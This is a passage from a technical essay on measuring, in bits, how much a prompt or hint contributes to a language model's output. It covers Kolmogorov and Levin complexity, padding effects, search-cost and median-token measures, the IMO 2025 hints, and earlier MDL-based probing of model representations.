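Pass's definition allows a better comparison because the tester can include the model's background instructions in both conditions. To measure the value of a hint for a proof, the tester would include the theorem in both conditions and the hint in only one. Otherwise the hint's measured value would include everything the model gained from learning which theorem to prove.

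### Random bits as programs

In Pass's version of Kolmogorov complexity, the program is the model's random choices and the prompt is part of the machine's starting state, whereas in Cosma's definition the prompt is the program.

A single random number between 0 and 1 can supply all the randomness in one run. The model divides the line from 0 to 1 among the possible first tokens, gives each an interval as long as its probability, and picks the token whose interval contains the number. It then divides that interval among the possible second tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and continues this way until it picks the end marker. Each complete output therefore has its own interval, whose length equals the output's probability.

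A program consists of the first few binary digits of the number. The first digit determines which half of the line contains the number, the first two determine which quarter, and the first m narrow it to an interval of length 2⁻ᵐ. If this interval lies entirely inside the interval of an output z, the model must output z whatever the later digits are. The complexity of z is the length of the shortest program that forces the model to output z.

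Suppose a model has only three possible outputs, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their intervals run from 0 to 0.5, from 0.5 to 0.8 and from 0.8 to 1. The program 0 forces A. The program 10 restricts the number to between 0.5 and 0.75, which forces B. C needs three digits, 111, because 11 restricts the number only to between 0.75 and 1, and part of that range is in B's interval. The surprisals are 1, 1.74 and 2.32 bits, so the programs are 0, 0.26 and 0.68 bits longer than the surprisals.

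The program can never be shorter than the surprisal, because an interval of length 2⁻ᵐ fits inside the output's interval only if 2⁻ᵐ is at most q, the output's probability. The program is also always less than 2 bits longer than the surprisal. Some power of two, s, is greater than q/4 and at most q/2. If we divide the line into steps of length s, the first step that begins inside the output's interval starts less than s from the interval's left end, so it ends less than 2s from that end. The interval has length q, and 2s is at most q, so the whole step fits. The program for this step has log₂(1/s) digits, which is less than log₂(1/q) + 2.

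A badly placed interval can use up nearly all of that margin. An output whose interval runs from 0.26 to 0.74 has a surprisal of 1.06 bits but needs a 3-bit program, because no half or quarter of the line fits inside the interval.

The prompt value is a difference between two complexities, each of which exceeds its surprisal by between 0 and 2 bits. The value computed from programs therefore differs from the value computed from likelihoods by less than 2 bits. This difference hardly matters for a prompt worth 200 bits, but it could be nearly as large as the value of a prompt that settles a four-option question, which is only 2 bits.

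### Random padding

A summary contains more information than a title and more of the author's ideas. As Amin and colleagues point out, Xie's data therefore cannot show which of the two the score measures. Telling them apart requires varying the information while keeping the ideas the same, which can be done with random text.

Pass gives the example of a proof with a random string attached. Suppose the proof has a surprisal of 750 bits with or without the prompt, and the prompt contains twenty random tokens for the model to copy. At 17 bits each, these tokens add 340 bits to the output's surprisal without the prompt and almost nothing with it. The prompt value is about 340 bits and the normalised score is 340/1,090, or 31 per cent, although the prompt did not make the proof any more likely.

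Amin and colleagues tried this on news articles. They added eight made-up details, such as the code "PX-7A9-A11", to a request that otherwise gave only a title, and asked the model to work them into the article. Across seven models, the average score rose by 0.13 to 0.27. With Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 0.55 to 0.75, higher than the 0.71 for prompts that supplied a summary of the article.

These comparisons involve two different articles, so Amin and colleagues also scored the same text twice. They appended the details to a finished article and calculated its score with and without the details in the prompt. Including the details in the prompt raised the score in all 2,100 cases, by an average of 32 to 51 points depending on the model. When the prompt contained different codes of the same form, the score was 16 to 29 points lower than with the right ones, so exact copying accounted for much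 of the gain.

A text's score is the average of its parts' scores, weighted by each part's share of the total surprisal. If an article accounts for four-fifths of the surprisal and scores 0.40, and a string of codes accounts for the rest and scores 0.95, the whole scores 0.51. Ordinary prose is easy for a model to predict, so a few codes can account for a large share of the surprisal. In the Llama articles, eight codes accounted for about half of it. Padding has little effect when the score is already high, and it did not raise the score of a complete draft that the model had only polished.

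One could reply that the prompt really did supply the codes. Amin and colleagues accept this if contribution means every bit that a prompt supplies. For the question of where an output came from, the measure is then right about the string as a whole, and the mistake is to apply its verdict to the proof or the news story inside it. (Whether a person wrote the prompt is a separate matter. Someone who types out their own ideas and someone who pastes them from another model may leave identical records.)

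### Prompts that make the answer less likely

If a misleading hint lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.01, the hint's value is −4.3 bits. A fall from 0.9 to 0.6 also gives a negative value, about −0.6 bits, so a negative value does not mean that the model got the answer wrong.

Even a correct hint can have a negative value. Pass gave a small reasoning model the first step of the official solution to each of twelve school mathematics problems. By his full measure, which also counts the model's thinking, the step consistently helped on six of them. Yet on five of those six, it made the right answer less likely when the model had to answer immediately. A prompt's effect on the likelihood of the answer is therefore a poor guide to whether its content is relevant or true.

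### One token worth hundreds of bits

Pass's one-token trigger exceeds the classical limit on how much information a prompt can hold about a target. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proves a general form of this limit, under which a single token could supply at most about 17 bits.

The limit holds for a universal machine because it can write the token for itself and then continue. A language model without the trigger can't do this, because if it wrote the trigger first, the trigger would be part of its output, and the output would no longer be z.

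A different baseline would restore the limit. Suppose the condition without a prompt instead used a hidden prompt of one token, picked at random from a vocabulary of 2¹⁷, and kept only what the model wrote next. The hidden token would be the trigger with probability 1/2¹⁷, so the probability of z would be at least P(z | p)/2¹⁷. Against this baseline, no one-token prompt could supply more than 17 bits. For longer prompts, the exact calculation is impractical because it requires a sum over every possible prompt of that length.

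With the ordinary measure, the tester therefore has to compare the value with the carried bits, as for the 500-token proof. The normalised score does not remove this need. In the example of 250 bits reduced to 50, the score is 80 per cent whether the prompt has one token or thirty, even though thirty tokens could hold all 200 bits saved. A low value also does not show that the prompt left the answer out, because a prompt that states an answer the model would have given anyway saves almost no bits.

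### Changing the target

Where a checker exists, Pass deals with padding by scoring only the checker's verdict. The model can reason at any length first, and the target is the word "accept", however the proof is worded.

For a model that answers at once, the same idea means comparing success rates. If the checker accepts one proof in 1,000 without a hint and one in two with it, the hint supplies log₂ 500, or about 9 bits, however long the proofs are. But the tester can no longer calculate the value from the token probabilities of a single text. If the model succeeds unaided only once in a million attempts, measuring that rate takes millions of runs. Pass used the final number in a fixed answer field as the standard target in his twelve problems, but he reports no experiment with a checker.

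News articles and essays have no checker, so Pass suggests rewriting the output before scoring it, using a procedure that does not depend on the prompt. He hopes this will remove the padding but keep the meaning, and leaves the exact definition and testing to future work. Amin and colleagues say that simply masking codes and numbers is not a good substitute, because it would also remove real measurements and would leave names and quotations open to the same trick.

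Sharma and colleagues have tested a related method that scores a finished document instead of a prompt. They use a model to extract a list of facts from the document and write a new version from the list. They then measure how surprising the new version is to a model that has only the task description, such as a headline. For reference, they repeat these steps with a document that the model wrote from the task description alone. They remove facts until the document and the reference are statistically indistinguishable, and the score is the fraction removed.

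The median score was 0.7 for 100 news articles written by people and 0 for articles that the model had written from the headline alone. Translating the human articles into German or Korean and back made little difference to how surprising their reconstructions were, so the method removes much of the effect of wording. Some of the effect remained. Text from a different model, and text that a paraphrasing program had altered to look human, scored between the two groups even though neither kind of text contained a person's ideas. Stricter rules for extracting facts reduced the gap between the paraphrased text and the original machine text by about 39 per cent. These rules would probably not help with padding, because an invented protocol code counts as a fact under them and would be listed with the others.

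## How should a hint that only saves thinking be counted?

A few lines of code that try every possible proof in order will find a proof of any provable theorem, so a proof has almost no Kolmogorov complexity given the theorem. Even a decisive hint can only shorten those few lines, and by this measure it is worth almost nothing. (Strictly, this holds for the first valid proof in the search order. To print a different one, the program also needs that proof's position among the valid ones.)

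The same puzzle arises for what a model learns in training. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, point out that a solver with a proof checker never has to study mathematics, so by the classical measures its training data give it no information about the proofs. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the example of AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman skill at board games from the rules and a learning algorithm. Both are simple to describe, so a short program can reproduce everything AlphaZero learned, which means that, measured by Kolmogorov complexity, it learned almost nothing.

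In these cases the hint or the training saves time, which Kolmogorov complexity does not measure. With a vocabulary of 2¹⁷ tokens, there are 2⁸⁵⁰⁰ strings of 500 tokens, too many for any computer to check.

### Charging for time

One remedy is to count only programs that finish within a fixed number of steps. The result then depends on the limit, because a low one rules out the exhaustive search and a high enough one lets it back in. In 1973 Leonid Levin avoided this choice by adding the logarithm of the running time to the program's length. The Levin complexity of z given p is

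Kt(z | p) = min [program length + log₂(running time)],

where the minimum is over all programs that print z when they receive p.

A search over programs shows the reason for the logarithm. Suppose someone can check answers but doesn't know which program will produce a correct one. They run all programs side by side and give each program of length ℓ a share 2^−ℓ of the total time. (By the Kraft inequality, these shares add up to at most one.) A program of length ℓ that needs T steps finishes once the total reaches 2^ℓ × T steps, and the logarithm of that total is ℓ + log₂ T. Adding one bit to the program's length therefore delays the answer as much as doubling the running time.

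For the 500-token proof, a program that writes out the text is about 8,500 bits long. Its running time of several thousand steps adds about 13 bits. The exhaustive search may be only 1,000 bits long, but its running time can add another 8,500, so it no longer has the lower total. If a prompt supplies the first 400 tokens, the program has to contain only the last 100, or 1,700 bits. The prompt saves 6,800 bits, compared with almost none under Kolmogorov complexity.

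However, a universal machine has no English or mathematics built in, so a program could use the hint "try induction" only if it also contained whatever is needed to interpret those words. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, Levin complexity is computable, but Pass cites results indicating that it cannot be computed efficiently.

Finzi and colleagues describe another limitation. A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that expands a short random seed into a long sequence. Cryptographers believe that no fast program can distinguish the output of some generators from coin tosses. If a generator expands a 128-bit seed into 10,000 bits, the sequence's Levin complexity is at most 128 plus the generator's length and the logarithm of its running time. But Finzi and colleagues prove that an observer with limited time and no seed needs nearly 10,000 bits to encode the sequence.

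A prompt that contains the seed is therefore worth at most a few hundred bits by Levin's measure, but nearly 10,000 bits to the observer with limited time. The two values differ because Levin's measure allows for a search through all 2¹²⁸ seeds, which the observer could never complete. Language models also have limited time, so a one-token trigger can be worth hundreds of bits to them.

The other half of Finzi's analysis is epiplexity, the length of the time-limited program that gives the shortest two-part code for a source of data. It therefore measures how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract. Because it describes a whole source, usually a dataset, it does not directly give the value of a hint for one answer.

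### Information as speed

Achille and Soatto replace the universal machine with a language model that thinks before it answers. Such a model writes out its working, often thousands of tokens, and then gives an answer, which in this theory a checker can accept or reject. A thinking route is the working from one run.

The length of a successful route is a poor measure of effort, because a lucky guess can make it short. Suppose the task is to find a 20-bit password by trial and error. One program tries all 2²⁰ possibilities, about a million. Another guesses the first ten bits at random and tries every possibility for the rest, which takes 1,024 trials but succeeds in only one run out of 1,024. To correct for this, Achille and Soatto divide a route's length by its probability, which gives about a million for both programs. They define the proper time of a task as the smallest such ratio over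 all successful routes.

The logarithm of this ratio is the route's surprisal plus the logarithm of its length. This is Levin's formula with the model's surprisal in place of the program's length. A search that always extends the partial route with the lowest ratio finds the answer in at most about twice the proper time.

The theorem they call "Information is speed" follows in one step. Let ℓ(h) be the surprisal of a successful route h, ℓ(h | p) its surprisal after a prompt p, and T(h) its length. The search takes 2^ℓ(h) × T(h) steps without the prompt and 2^ℓ(h | p) × T(h) with it. The lengths cancel, so

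log₂(speed-up) = ℓ(h) − ℓ(h | p).

This is the same likelihood ratio, applied to the thinking instead of the finished text. Achille and Soatto state the theorem for training data and extend it to prompts. They calculate that ten well-chosen bits of prompt make the search about 1,024 times as fast. A prompt that spells out the whole route reduces the route's surprisal to zero and leaves only the time needed to carry out the steps.

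The theorem requires a checker and a well-organised search. If the model is just left to run until it finishes, even a small chance that a run never ends makes the expected time infinite. The theorem also assumes that the same route is best with and without the prompt, which is often false for hints. If a hint replaces a route of 64,000 tokens with an equally probable one of 2,000, the search is 32 times as fast, but the likelihoods reflect none of that gain. Finally, the surprisals have to come from a real model. Using Kolmogorov complexity given the task would bring back the original puzzle, because a short program could find the shortest successful route by exhaustive search.

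Most tasks have many successful routes, and for these Achille and Soatto use a different measure, the search cost. Let F(t) be the probability that the model reaches an accepted answer within t steps. Restarting the model every t steps until it succeeds takes 1/F(t) runs on average, or t/F(t) steps in total. The search cost is the lowest value of t/F(t) over all cut-offs t.

Suppose a model succeeds within 1,000 tokens in 1 per cent of runs and within 10,000 tokens in half of them. Restarting every 1,000 tokens until a run succeeds takes 100,000 tokens on average, while restarting every 10,000 takes 20,000, so the longer cut-off is better. If a hint lets half the runs succeed within 1,000 tokens, the average falls to 2,000 tokens, a tenfold saving, or 3.3 bits. The tester doesn't need to know the best cut-off in advance, because a standard schedule of restarts comes within a logarithmic factor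 of the lowest possible average.

### Pricing the thinking

Pass also combines probability with time, but he treats the thinking as given and asks how hard the target is to produce from there. The tester samples a thinking route and considers stopping it after each token. At each possible stopping point, the model's token probabilities give the surprisal of the target if the model had to answer immediately. The tester adds the logarithm of the cost of getting that far and keeps the lowest sum. For one route, the numbers at four of the stopping points might be:

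| Cost so far, in tokens | Logarithm of the cost | Surprisal of the target | Sum in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 7 | 20 | 27 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| 4,096 | 12 | 1 | 13 |
| 8,192 | 13 | 0.5 | 13.5 |

The best place to stop is after 4,096 tokens, where the sum is lowest, at 13 bits. Further thinking makes the answer a little more likely but raises the sum. The tester repeats this for many routes and takes the median of their lowest sums, then does the same with the prompt included. The prompt's value is the difference between the two medians. If the median is 13 bits without a hint and 11 with it, the hint is worth 2 bits.

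These bits convert directly into the number of tokens needed to produce the target. After 4,096 tokens the surprisal is 1 bit, so the model gives the target half the time and needs two attempts on average, for a total of 8,192 tokens, or 2¹³. A median of 11 bits corresponds to 2,048 tokens, a quarter as many. Pass proves in general that if a prompt is worth b bits, producing the target without it typically takes 2ᵇ times as many tokens. This count covers repeated answers from the same thinking route and excludes any search for a better route.

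With a checker, the target is the checker's acceptance. Its surprisal is zero if the thinking so far contains a valid proof and infinite otherwise. Each route is therefore measured by the number of tokens the model uses before the first valid proof appears, and the prompt's value is the base-2 logarithm of the median without the prompt divided by the median with it. If a hint reduces the median from 64,000 tokens to 2,000, it is worth log₂ 32, or 5 bits. If fewer than half the routes ever succeed, the median is infinite and the tester has to use a lower quantile, such as the 20th percentile.

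If the prompt contains a complete proof that the model only has to copy, the model generates about 500 tokens instead of 64,000, and the prompt is worth 7 bits. The proof can carry up to 8,500 bits, but nearly all of them are redundant, because the model could have found a proof itself by generating 128 times as many tokens. The same prompt could be worth hundreds of bits if we instead measured how much it raises the likelihood of one exact text. When the model may think for longer and any valid proof counts, a prompt has a high value only if it supplies something the model would struggle to find.

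A hint's value in bits depends on how the tester counts thinking. A model reads its input in parallel but writes one token at a time, so by default Pass gives writing a token 32 times the weight of reading one. An alternative rule treats the thinking as already written, so the model only has to reread it. Long thinking then counts for much less, which usually reduces the value of a hint that only shortens it.

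The number of tokens is also a poor measure of how hard a problem is for an ordinary algorithm. In *LLM Complexity*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave five models twelve standard computing problems and compared the models' average output length with the worst-case running time of the best algorithms. The rank correlations were between 0.01 and 0.21, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Sorting a list is fast for a computer but took the models many tokens, because the answer is long. They used fewer tokens on some search problems where they could guess good candidates without trying every combination.

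Tokens can still measure how much a prompt saves a particular model, but a saving doesn't necessarily mean that the prompt supplied part of the answer. For example, an instruction to be concise might halve the tokens a model writes before reaching a proof. Pass's measure would count this as 1 bit, even though the instruction contains nothing about the theorem.

### Typical routes and lucky ones

Pass takes the median because he wants to know what a prompt does for a typical run. Achille and Soatto's F(t) instead averages the probability of success over all routes. A few lucky routes can dominate that average, and when success depends on one route in a billion, a tester may need billions of samples to estimate the average.

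The choice of measure can change a hint's value by several bits. Suppose that without a hint, one run in 1,000 finds the key idea and succeeds after 1,000 tokens, while the rest take 10 million. With the hint, every run succeeds after 1,000 tokens. The median falls from 10 million tokens to 1,000, so the hint is worth 13.3 bits by Pass's measure. By Achille and Soatto's search cost, it is worth only 10, because someone without the hint could stop every run after 1,000 tokens and would need 1,000 runs on average to succeed, or one million tokens in total.

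The search cost is more useful to someone who can run the model many times and check every result, while the median is more useful to someone who will run it once and wait. Pass shows that the two are closely related when there is a checker. Replacing the median with the cost of the luckiest fraction δ of routes, adding log₂(1/δ) bits for their rarity, and choosing the δ that minimizes the total gives the logarithm of the search cost.

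### Twelve school problems

Pass took his twelve school problems from GSM8K, a collection with worked solutions. He sampled 100 problems and kept the first twelve whose solutions had at least three steps, using the first step of each solution as the hint. In one problem, 300 birds visit a lake on the first day, twice as many on the second, and 200 fewer on the third than on the second. The hint is the calculation that 600 birds came on the second day, and the answer is the three-day total, 1,300.

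The model was a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters. For each problem, Pass sampled 64 thinking routes with the hint and 64 without it. He placed the hint at the start of the model's thinking, as if the model had written it. In a preliminary comparison, the same hint had much less effect when it was in the user's message, perhaps because the model treated it as a claim to check.

The hint consistently helped on six problems, with a positive value at the median and at the 20 and 80 per cent quantiles. These six include all five problems on which the hint made a correct immediate answer less likely. For example, a model that has just read that there were 600 birds on the second day may well answer 600. The hint still helped on those five because it reduced the further thinking the model needed to reach the right answer.

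Under the rule that counts only rereading the thinking, the hint's value fell to nearly zero in several of the six cases. In those cases, the hint seems mainly to have saved the model from writing out working it could have produced itself. In others, a substantial value remained, which suggests that the hint also led the model to a better line of thought. On the other six problems, the effect was harmful, negligible or mixed, with some hints helping at one quantile and hurting at another.

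Twelve problems are enough to show that Pass's measure and the immediate likelihood can disagree, but too few to show how often they do. Six successes out of twelve are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with first steps helping on anywhere from about 21 to 79 per cent of such problems. The individual values are also rough, since by Pass's error bound, 64 routes per condition give about 97 per cent confidence only that both estimated medians lie between the true 30th and 70th percentiles. Pass tested only one small model, and it may have seen the problems, which come from a public training set. He presents the experiment as an illustration of the method.

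### How much a hint can be worth

A model that thinks can sometimes come up with a hint by itself, which limits what the hint is worth. Suppose that without the prompt, the model would begin its thinking with the hint p with probability q. In those runs it continues exactly as it would if someone had placed p there, because its next tokens depend only on the text so far. Its overall probability of producing the target z, averaged over all routes, is therefore at least

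P(z) ≥ q × P(z | p).

Dividing and taking logarithms gives

log₂ [P(z | p) / P(z)] ≤ log₂(1/q).

A hint that the model would write for itself one time in 100 counts for at most 6.6 bits, however much it helps. This is the classical limit, the hint's own surprisal. A one-token trigger can exceed it when the model answers immediately, but not when the model thinks first, because the model can then write the trigger in its thinking without adding it to the output.

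Nearly the same bound applies to the search cost. The unaided model also has to write the hint, but a ten-token hint in a 1,000-token route adds only about 0.01 bits. The bound does not apply to Pass's median, because the model may write the hint so rarely that a typical route doesn't contain it. In the lucky-routes example, q is 1/1,000, so the bound is 10 bits, but the median gives 13.3 bits.

A well-known example of such hints comes from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*, reported that Google's model solved five of the six problems. Their system had the model write a solution, improve it, then repeatedly check and correct it, and accepted a solution only after it passed five checks in a row. For two of the problems, they added a sentence right after the problem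 statement. Problem 1, about covering a triangular array of points with lines, was followed by "Let us try to solve the problem by induction." Problem 2, a geometry proof, was followed by "Let us try to solve the problem by analytic geometry."

Huang and Yang acknowledged that these were hints but argued that they mainly saved computation. Induction is a standard method for statements about all positive integers, so a system that explored several approaches would certainly try it. The bound expresses this argument in bits. If the model would use induction without the hint in one run out of ten, the hint is worth at most 3.3 bits, and if it would do so in one run out of 100, at most 6.6 bits. The probability q should include every way of proposing induction that would work as well as the given sentence, so it can be much larger than the probability of those exact words.

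The bound is only approximate in this case, because the hints were in the user's message rather than in the model's thinking. Pass's preliminary comparison suggests this difference in placement can matter. A model may also persist longer with a method the user has asked for than with one it has thought of itself.

Later, Huang and Yang removed the two sentences, changed nothing else, and obtained solutions to both problems using more computation. They concluded that the hints had improved efficiency rather than given the model a new ability. Even if the computation had risen a thousandfold, each hint would have been worth only about 10 bits, far too few to contain a solution several pages long. The first version of the paper had only the hinted solutions to these two problems, so readers could not tell whether the model would have chosen the right method without a hint one time in ten or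 one in a million. At one in a million, the bound would have allowed each hint to be worth up to 20 bits.

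## What did earlier work on probes learn from counting bits?

From 2019 onwards, researchers who study the inside of language models ran into the same difficulty as people who test models with prompts. They wanted to find out what a model had learned, but the probes they used could learn the answer themselves. Several tried to solve this by counting bits.

A probe is a small classifier trained on the vectors inside a language model. As the model processes a sentence, each of its layers computes a vector for every word. A researcher collects these vectors for many sentences in which people have marked each word as a noun, a verb and so on, then trains the probe to predict the marks from the vectors, leaving the language model unchanged. "Run" is a verb in "they run" and a noun in "a long run", so a probe that gets both right must be using something in the vector that reflects the rest of the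 sentence.

A probe's high accuracy on new sentences doesn't necessarily show that the model's vectors encode parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the vectors preserve the sentence, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. The probe may therefore have learned grammar from its training labels, just as a model may have copied an answer from its prompt.

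### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang measured how much a probe can learn by itself by training it on what they called a control task, in which the labels have nothing to do with language. For each distinct word, they drew one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word, so "run" might always be tagged as a preposition. The probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. With 10,000 words and equally likely tags, it would have to store about 55,000 bits.

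The selectivity of a probe is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. For the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, the results in per cent were:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit probe scored only 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on real tags but 21.6 points higher on random ones, so its extra capacity went almost entirely into memorising. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the same kind of probe scored 92.3 per cent on the real labels and 93.0 on the random ones.

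A researcher can make a probe more selective by giving it fewer hidden units or, for parts of speech, fewer training examples. Dropout, the usual way to limit a probe, did not reliably help. However, the researcher has to pick the limit by hand, and accuracy and selectivity can rank layers differently. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer was more accurate than its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4).

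### Sending the labels

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a code length that reflects both the probe's size and the amount of data it needs. Suppose Alice has the vectors and the tags for a set of sentences, and Bob has only the vectors. Alice wants to send Bob the tags in as few bits as possible. If she ignores the vectors, sending n tags from a set of K takes n log₂ K bits. If she and Bob both had the same trained probe, each tag would need only as many bits as its surprisal under that probe. But Bob doesn't have the probe, and if the count left out the bits needed to get it to him, a probe could memorise the tags without adding to the total.

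One solution is the variational code, a two-part code that describes first the probe and then the tags. Writing out the weights in full would be far too expensive. Voita and Titov's probe had about two million weights, which at 16 bits each would take some 33 million bits, while the tags themselves take only about 5.2 million with no probe at all. Alice therefore describes each weight only as precisely as the task requires. She and Bob agree in advance on a probability distribution α over the weights, and training produces a narrower distribution β over weights that work well. The code length is

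KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)],

where xᵢ is a vector, yᵢ is its tag, and E is the average over weights θ drawn from β. The first term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the number of bits needed to narrow α down to β. If α is uniform over a range and any value in one quarter of that range works equally well, the weight costs 2 bits. Alice saves bits here for the same reason that naming a working prompt is cheaper when many prompts work.

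The other solution is prequential coding, which Voita and Titov call the online code. Alice never sends the probe. Instead, she and Bob agree on its architecture, its training procedure and the random seed, so that both will get the same probe from the same data. She sends the first block of tags at log₂ K bits each. Both of them train the probe on that block, and Alice uses it to encode the next one. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the tags. The total is

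t₁ log₂ K − Σⱼ Σᵢ log₂ p_θⱼ(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where tⱼ is the number of tags sent by the end of block j, θⱼ is the probe trained on those tags, and the inner sum runs over the tags in block j + 1. Alice encodes each tag before the probe has trained on it, so memorising it afterwards saves nothing on that tag and helps only if the same word comes up again.

Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels in four blocks, and the probe learns real labels faster than random ones:

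| Labels sent | Bits per label, real | Total, real | Bits per label, random | Total, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 125 | 1.0 | 125 | 1.0 | 125 |
| 126 to 250 | 0.6 | 75 | 1.0 | 125 |
| 251 to 500 | 0.2 | 50 | 0.8 | 200 |
| 501 to 1,000 | 0.1 | 50 | 0.5 | 250 |
| All | | 300 | | 700 |

After training on all 1,000 labels, the probe might need just 0.05 bits per label in both cases, and its accuracy would then be about the same. The code lengths still differ by 400 bits because the probe took longer to learn the random labels. Voita and Titov treat the code length minus what the final probe would need as the cost of the probe. Here the final probe would need 50 bits, so the probe costs 250 bits for the real labels and 650 for the random ones. (Excess description length, a later measure for fine-tuning, uses nearly the same subtraction.)

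### Accuracy against code length

Voita and Titov tested their method on Hewitt and Liang's data, which has about 950,000 training tags. The probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The table gives the online code length in thousands of bits:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
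| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

In layer 1, the accuracies for real and random tags are less than six points apart, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits. A random tag takes about 0.55 bits and a real one about 0.1. Sending a tag without a probe takes 5.5 bits.

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the part-of-speech tags. The layer 0 vector for a word is the same in every sentence. This vector is enough to determine a random tag, which depends only on the word, but no probe can use it to tell whether "run" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence. Voita and Titov say that accuracy gives the wrong result here and code length the right one. It would be fairer to say that the two measure different things. The random tags are easier to predict from layer 0 once the probe has learned which tag goes with each word,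 and code length also counts the bits needed to learn this.

The variational code gave similar results, with 85,000 bits for the real tags in layer 1 and 470,000 for the random ones. Its training also removes units the probe doesn't need. The two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

Code length also depended less on arbitrary choices than accuracy did. Voita and Titov tried ten combinations of depth and width for the probe. In eight of them, accuracy in layer 0 was higher for the random tags, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. With one random seed, accuracy on real tags was higher in layer 1 than in layer 2 (97.48 against 97.31 per cent), and with another it was lower (97.38 against 97.48). Code length differed clearly between these layers over five seeds.

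They also compared ELMo with a copy whose weights above layer 0 were random. For parts of speech, accuracy was 97.8 per cent with layer 1 of the trained model and 95.7 per cent with the random copy, but the random copy's code was about 50 per cent longer (294,000 bits against 192,000). The trained model had the shorter code in nearly all comparisons across seven tasks. One exception was deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, where the variational code for layer 2 was slightly shorter for the random copy, although the online code was clearly shorter for the trained model. So the two ways of counting usually agree, but a small difference in one may not mean much.

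### Information that a reader can use

A more basic objection is that a model's vectors can't contain any information about grammar that the sentence lacks. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, define probing as estimating the mutual information between the vectors and the tags, which is the average number of bits by which the vectors reduce uncertainty about the tags. The model computes the vectors from the sentence, and processing data cannot increase its mutual information with anything else. If no two sentences give the same vectors, which is a mild assumption, the sentence can be recovered from the vectors, so no information is lost either. The vectors of BERT, another language model of the time, therefore hold exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentence does, and we know this before training any probe.

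Pimentel and colleagues argue that researchers should always use the most accurate probe available, however large, because a weaker one only underestimates the information in the vectors. They see no difference between a probe learning the task and the vectors encoding it. They also object to control tasks because these penalise memorisation, which is a large part of knowing a language.

Pimentel and colleagues tested BERT on eleven languages against fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context. The English tags had an uncertainty of 3.61 bits each. The best probe reduced this to 0.23 bits with BERT's vectors and to 0.39 with fastText's, so BERT supplied only 0.16 bits more. BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages. In Turkish it did 0.13 bits worse, which should be impossible, because BERT's vectors also identify the word. Pimentel and colleagues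 attribute this to limited training data and conclude that researchers need a definition of how easy information is to extract.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had published such a definition two months earlier. Their example is an encrypted message. By the classical measure, it holds as much information about the enemy's plans as the decrypted text, because someone with unlimited computing power could break the code. For anyone else it is nearly worthless. They therefore specify a family V of predictors that the reader is able to use. Let H_V(Y | X) be the lowest average surprisal of Y that any predictor in V achieves when it sees X, and H_V(Y) the lowest without X. The usable information is

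I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

Usable information equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible function. If V contains only simple functions, processing the input can increase usable information. Decrypting a message does this, and BERT can do it for a linear probe by turning a sentence into vectors from which the grammar is easy to extract. Similarly, a hint in plain English may give a language model many bits of usable information, while an encrypted copy gives it none.

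Usable information does not depend on how hard it is to find the best predictor in V, and a large enough V could include a predictor that has memorised the random tags. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) addresses this by limiting the reader's data, so that the measured information depends on how many labels the reader has seen. The online code also accounts for learning, since the labels Alice sends early on take the most bits.

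### How many labels to send

The online code length includes the bits needed while the probe is still learning, so it depends on the number of labels. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, plot the probe's average surprisal on new labels against the number of labels it has trained on. An accuracy test corresponds to one point on this curve, mutual information is determined by the curve's limit with unlimited data, and the online code length is the area under the curve up to the size of the dataset. If the curves for two representations cross, a larger dataset can reverse their ranking.

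One example uses strings of random bits. Each string is labeled by whether the number of ones in certain secret positions is odd or even. One representation of the string is its label, with occasional errors, and the other is the string itself.

Suppose the strings have 100 bits and the noisy label is wrong one time in ten. A probe with the noisy label is right 90 per cent of the time from the start and always needs about 0.47 bits per label. A learner with the strings can treat each label as an equation about the secret positions. It needs one bit for each new equation, and after 100 independent equations it knows the positions and needs no more bits. For 100 labels, the noisy representation takes 47 bits and the strings take nearly 100. The ranking reverses for 1,000 labels, where the noisy representation takes about 470 bits and the strings about 100.

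Whitney and colleagues propose surplus description length, which requires the researcher to say in advance how low the surprisal must be for the task to count as solved. If L(i) is the average surprisal after i labels and ε is the chosen tolerance, the measure adds up only the excess:

Σᵢ max(0, L(i) − ε).

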